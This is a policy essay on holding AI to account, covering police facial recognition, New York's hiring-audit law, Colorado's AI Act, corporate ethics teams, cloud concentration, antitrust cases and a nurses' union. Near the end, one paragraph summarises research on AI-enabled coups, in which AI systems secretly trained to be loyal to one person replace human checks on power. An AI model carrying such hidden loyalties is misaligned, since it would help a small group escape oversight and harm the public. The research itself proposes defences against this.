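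Other harms get worse as accuracy improves. A camera that recognises everyone is better at finding a wanted burglar, but also at recording who attended a demonstration. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, says she has avoided protests where police were using the cameras. She and Thompson challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy and lost in April 2026. The judges found the policy clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions about where, why and against whom officers use the technology (High Court of Justice, *Press Summary*, 2026). Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the claimants brought a narrow case, so the court did not have to decide whether using the technology was necessary, and that they barely developed their concerns about discrimination.

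Police also decide whom to scan. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and search for a match on the spot. In its 2023 tests, the laboratory found that NEC's software identified every person correctly in searches of this kind. Yet 24 per cent of the people officers chose to scan in 2025 were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7 per cent of the area's population and 11 per cent of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). Officers scanned only 271 people in total, so the share could shift from year to year, but improving the software would not change whom they choose to scan.

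A low error rate also doesn't show that a deployment is worthwhile. In a trial on London's railways, police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. London then expanded its use, Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. By the Home Office's count, fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests in six months, but a fairness metric would not distinguish between the two deployments.

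### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor must be independent, the audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 per cent of Black applicants and 40 per cent of white applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75.

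The employer must publish the impact ratio of 0.75, but that ratio does not violate Local Law 144, which sets no minimum. It does fall below the federal 80 per cent guideline, so a rejected applicant might use it in a discrimination case. An employer with poor figures therefore has a good reason not to publish them.

Most employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for disclosures from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover only tools whose output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Outsiders can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

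The city did little to find out which companies were complying with the law. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's telephone helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

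Much of the fault lies in the law, which let employers decide whether it covered them, relied on complaints from applicants who rarely know that software rejected them, and set no consequence for a bad result. Its record is therefore weak evidence of how audits would work with a passing standard and active inspections. Critics can fairly reply that legislators tend to pass weak audit laws, as the AI Now Institute argued about Washington State.

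Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users also had to carry out impact assessments, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties. Technology companies and business groups lobbied against the law, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law centred on notices and explanations to the people affected, due to start in January 2027. Companies seem to have objected to the legal duty behind the assessments, since they would have had little reason to resist the law if assessments were simply good publicity.

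An audit with no such duty behind it can still be useful to a vendor. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn of "audit washing", in which a weak or misleading audit gives a system unearned credibility. In January 2021 the recruitment software company HireVue publicised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and found that it covered one narrow use and left out the features that had drawn the most criticism. If the legitimation argument is right, audits should increase sales. HireVue may have won customers this way, but neither Engler's account nor the New York studies measured the effect of audits on sales.

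### What can a company's own ethics team stop?

Many AI companies also check their own systems. Responsible-AI teams write internal standards, test products before launch and advise the managers who build them. They often use fairness toolkits, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. A developer loads a model's predictions along with each person's group, and the toolkit calculates fairness metrics and offers corrections like those in the Ontario college study. The toolkit cannot delay a launch, so someone in the company needs the authority to do that.

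Critics call such work "ethics washing" when it wards off regulation without changing much. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He said the group had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and then softened them under pressure from industry members.

Internal work has nevertheless changed products. In 2021 a Twitter team led by Rumman Chowdhury tested the program that chose which part of a photograph to display. The team found that the program modestly favored women over men and white people over Black people, and Twitter largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. In 2022 Microsoft, applying its own responsible-AI standard, announced that it would withdraw features that inferred people's emotions, age and gender from their faces, including the gender classifier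 that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. Contrary to what the legitimation argument predicts, Microsoft decided that it should not sell the classifier at all, even though it had fixed most of the classifier's measured bias in 2018.

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 showed how little protection corporate AI ethics teams have. Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices in their training data. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a leaving date if Google would not meet her conditions. She also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's treatment of women and minority staff.

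Google treated Gebru's reply to her managers as an immediate resignation, which she disputes. It also said that parts of her email to colleagues were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before the deadline and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's supporters said that reviewers often approved papers at short notice and that the objections should have led to revisions. Both sides accept that management could decide whether its critics published under the company's name, which matters more here than whether she resigned. Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files.

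Management can also abolish a team. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the company laid off nearly all of Chowdhury's group. In March 2023, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company policy. The eliminated team had helped designers apply that policy while executives were pressing to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

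Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found similar pressures when they interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Launches took priority, ethics work was hard to capture in the metrics companies use to judge staff, and reorganisations broke up relationships with product teams. Much depended on whether individuals were willing to raise objections at some risk to their careers.

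Evidence from Meta in 2025 suggests that the power to block a product can shrink or go unused. In May, NPR reported on internal plans to automate up to 90 per cent of the company's risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers had to approve changes before they reached users. Under the plan, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said people would still review new and complex issues. In August, Reuters revealed internal rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them.

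## Can antitrust and limits on control of compute and data hold AI companies to account?

Managers can overrule an ethics team, but they have to obey a court that orders them to sell a business or share data with rivals. The AI Now Institute wants governments to seek such orders because it thinks a few firms control what everyone else needs to build AI. Figures from the research group Epoch AI mostly support this claim for compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

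Businesses that don't own data centres rent computing power through the cloud. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26 per cent of the world cloud market, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to industry figures reported by Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Their combined share barely changed, from 62 per cent a year earlier to 61 per cent, even though the market had grown by more than half.

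Competition lawyers would not call the cloud market extremely concentrated. They often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a market with a single seller scores 10,000. The cloud market scores about 1,350, below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. The supply of chips for training the largest models may be more concentrated, but a regulator would have to prove that this is a separate market.

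### How cloud companies gain a hold on AI developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Some of these cloud companies have also invested in them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment in total.

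In a typical deal, the cloud company buys a stake in the developer, and the developer promises to spend much of the money on that company's cloud. The investor therefore gets much of its money back as sales and keeps the stake. The developer gets large amounts of computing power at a discount. FTC staff reported that the investor also sees confidential technical plans and sales figures, which one cloud company called a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand. All three cloud companies also build their own AI models. A developer that wants to leave may face contract restrictions and need a long time to move its software to different chips.

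The staff did not conclude that the deals harmed competition, a question they said was beyond the study's scope. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, issued three days before he became the FTC's chair, Ferguson (2025) dismissed their list of possible effects as speculation. He thought AI might be the biggest challenge yet to Big Tech's dominance, but he also wanted the FTC to make sure the incumbents did not control the challengers.

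The commitments have since grown much larger. Anthropic has pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX's AI business and Google's parent company, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is about 12 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate, though revenue is rising fast. Anthropic must pay much of the money whether or not it uses the computers.

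### How AI Now's 2025 claims have held up

In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues wrote that the leading companies had hardly changed in two years, and listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. That still looks right. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (which bought xAI in 2026) and the AI labs of Google and Meta as the developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026. SpaceX, with 3 per cent of the market, and Anthropic, with 2 per cent, have also entered the top ten cloud companies.

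Brennan and colleagues also wrote that AI had no profitable uses, and none on the horizon. That was wrong within a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The adjusted figure leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. The official accounts show an $80 billion loss, mostly from revaluing convertible notes, but Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment.

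OpenAI is still losing money. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, while *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that if the losses bring on a crash, dominant firms could buy up their weakened rivals. AI Now's mistake about profits barely weakens its case about power, since either a boom or a bust could leave a few firms in control.

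Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger problem for that case. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two congressional committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they were cheap, adaptable and good, according to the news site The Record. A company that downloads a model no longer depends on the developer for access. It still needs chips to run the model, and may well rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

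The same models cast doubt on the idea that Big Tech's private data gives it a lasting lead. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders without Google's search records or Facebook's posts. OpenAI accused one of them, DeepSeek, of training on the answers of OpenAI's models, a shortcut known as distillation. If distillation works well, a leader's private data protects it only until rivals can query its products. Search is different because Google learns from every click which results people wanted, and a new search engine has few clicks to learn from. It is not yet clear whether the records of people using chatbots and coding tools will become a similar advantage.

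### What economists and the companies expect

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek and the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra found fierce competition among AI developers but doubted it would last. Training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap. A $1 billion training run costs $10 per customer for a firm with 100 million customers and $100 for a firm with 10 million, so the larger firm can charge less. Anthropic's accounts fit this pattern. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. Korinek and Vipra also worried that companies active at several stages, from chips to finished products, could favour their own models.

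In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that firms can design technology to replace and monitor workers or to make them more capable, and that the choice depends on who has power. They see breaking up the largest firms as useful but insufficient, because smaller firms with the same business model would have the same reasons to automate jobs and collect data. They also want a tax on digital advertising and stronger worker organisations.

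The companies say that they already face intense competition and that their partnerships create more of it, as Microsoft argued when the FTC opened its study in January 2024. Anthropic is good evidence for this. It was founded in 2021, grew with money from Amazon and Google, and now competes with Google's own models. Partnerships can also become less restrictive, as when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power in October 2025. In the same agreement, however, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Partnerships have helped new developers enter the market, but those developers still depend on the largest cloud companies.

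### Two illegal monopolies and no break-up

US enforcers have tried to break up big technology companies three times and failed each time, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

| Case | Did the judge find an illegal monopoly? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, search | Yes, August 2024 | September 2025: Google keeps its Chrome browser, but must share some search data and stop making exclusive deals |
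| Google, advertising technology | Yes, April 2025 | September 2026: Google keeps the business, under a monitor |
| Meta, Instagram and WhatsApp | No, November 2025 | No remedy |

In the search case, Google had paid Apple and others billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine on their devices. The Justice Department wanted Google to sell Chrome. Judge Amit Mehta refused, partly because Google had not used Chrome to carry out the illegal conduct. He also wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He saw less need for drastic action because investors were investing heavily in AI companies that looked better placed to challenge Google than any search engine had been for years. But he worried that Google would use the same tactics again, so he extended the ban on exclusive deals to its AI assistant, Gemini.

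Brennan and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same hearings. They took OpenAI's offer to buy Chrome as evidence that AI start-ups can't reach enough customers without Big Tech's infrastructure. The judge is more convincing here, since ChatGPT attracted hundreds of millions of users without a browser of its own. AI Now's argument is much stronger for compute, which the search case did not address.

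Google also kept its advertising technology business (Katz, 2026, *Google Avoids Breakup of Ad Tech Business in Antitrust Ruling*). Judge Leonie Brinkema called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (Hendrix, 2026) includes two different explanations of the outcome from supporters of the lawsuits. Barry Lynn, director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accused both judges of cowardice. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcer now at Princeton, blamed the government's poor preparation. Google said that separating its systems was nearly impossible, even as it advertised how well its AI could rewrite software, and the government had not recruited the engineers to show otherwise.

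Lynn agreed with much of this and added that the case had suffered when the Trump administration took it over. Kshirsagar's explanation is more useful to future enforcers, because they can hire engineers but can't choose braver judges. It fits the advertising case better than the search case, where Mehta doubted both whether a sale was justified and whether it would work. Lynn also claimed a less visible success, that years of litigation had deterred Google from buying more companies.

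The Meta case shows how delay can defeat an antitrust suit. The FTC sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta held a monopoly in the present, and that it had failed to do so now that TikTok and YouTube were competing for people's time. AI Now had counted the case among the "major legal wins" five months before the ruling. The FTC has appealed.

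The search case isn't over either. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states want a ban on all payments for default placement (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the whole verdict overturned and argues in its brief that it won its customers by competing on merit (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), more than six years after the government sued.

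### Rules that do not wait for a monopoly trial

In *Too little, too late*, former US regulators Baer and Wheeler argue that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets. Britain has adopted an alternative. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search for five years. The regulator can now set rules for Google's conduct without first proving that it broke the law, and can fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover if it breaks them. The status covers the AI summaries that appear above search results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the regulator proposed letting publishers keep their work out of the summaries without losing their place in ordinary results.

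For compute, law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed in 2024 that governments regulate parts of the AI industry somewhat like railways or electricity networks. Cloud companies might have to serve all customers on equal terms, or stay out of the business of making AI models. The EU has taken a smaller step with its Data Act, which requires cloud companies to make switching easier and bans switching charges from January 2027. That should help customers that want to move their files, but would do little for a developer that has already committed to spending billions of dollars with one supplier.

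Limits on data have had a more direct effect, but on smaller companies. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The FTC combined the two approaches by using evidence of unequal errors to justify a ban, and so the case passed all three tests of accountability. However, Rite Aid only used the technology, and the order didn't stop its suppliers from selling to others.

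### Would more competition make AI fairer or safer?

Vendors of hiring software sell to employers, who may prefer a cheap tool to a fair one. A job applicant rejected by the software can't take her business elsewhere, and fifty competing vendors could all sell biased tools. Clearview AI was a small start-up when it built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs taken from the web, so breaking up Google would not have stopped it.

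AI Now can reply that it never proposed antitrust alone, and that its bright-line rules would also bind small vendors. Concentration can also make discrimination worse. If fifty employers use different programs, an applicant misjudged by one may do well with the next, but if they all use the same model, she may fail everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person*, a 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, tested this idea and found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Results were mixed for systems that shared an underlying model, and depended on how developers had adapted it.

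Some safety researchers worry instead that powerful AI will spread too widely. With more developers, a regulator has more companies to watch, and companies are under more pressure to release products early. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues warned that users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and that its developer can't recall it. Anyone who sees a serious risk of AI helping to make weapons has a reason to prefer a few closely supervised companies.

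But supervision is hard when the companies are very powerful, which also worries safety researchers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. AI systems that replaced these people could remove that check, especially if developers had secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person. They recommend inspecting models for such hidden loyalties and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. Several institutions could share that access without anyone publishing the model. Their proposal also relies on audits, but not ones that measure fairness.

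### Who writes the rules?

Structural remedies usually need new laws, and the companies they would restrain lobby heavily. Technology companies spend €151 million a year lobbying the EU, according to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by 16 months to December 2027. Big Tech had pressed for looser rules, as had European companies including Airbus. This lobbying probably contributed to the delay, as did the lateness of the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

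In the United States, the dispute is about whether states may regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considers too burdensome. The industry is divided. A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour a single national standard, while Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

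Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, threatens aud requirements as much as prohibitions. Colorado's original law required assessments and still drew fierce opposition. Asking only for audits therefore gives campaigners little protection from lobbying, unless the audits are too weak for companies to oppose.

### What the nurses won

Workers can sometimes get rules without a legislature. National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, objects to software that hospitals use to estimate how sick each patient is and decide how many nurses a shift needs. California law sets a minimum number of nurses and requires hospitals to add more when patients need more care, so a program that scores patients as healthier than they are can leave a ward short of staff.

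In a survey the union published in 2024, about half of the nurses who responded said their employer used such software. Of those, 69 per cent said its scores differed from their own assessments. The union ran the survey itself, and unhappy nurses may have been more likely to answer. But nurses can compare the score with the patient, which few outside auditors can do.

The union had already reported success against one such system at Kaiser Permanente. In January 2026, nearly 15,000 members of its New York affiliate went on strike at three large hospital groups over staffing, pay and AI. The union says the contracts that ended the strike in February included safeguards on the use of AI. Hospitals that break these safeguards face grievances and possibly another strike. The software companies did not sign the contracts and can keep selling the same products to hospitals where nurses have no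 union.
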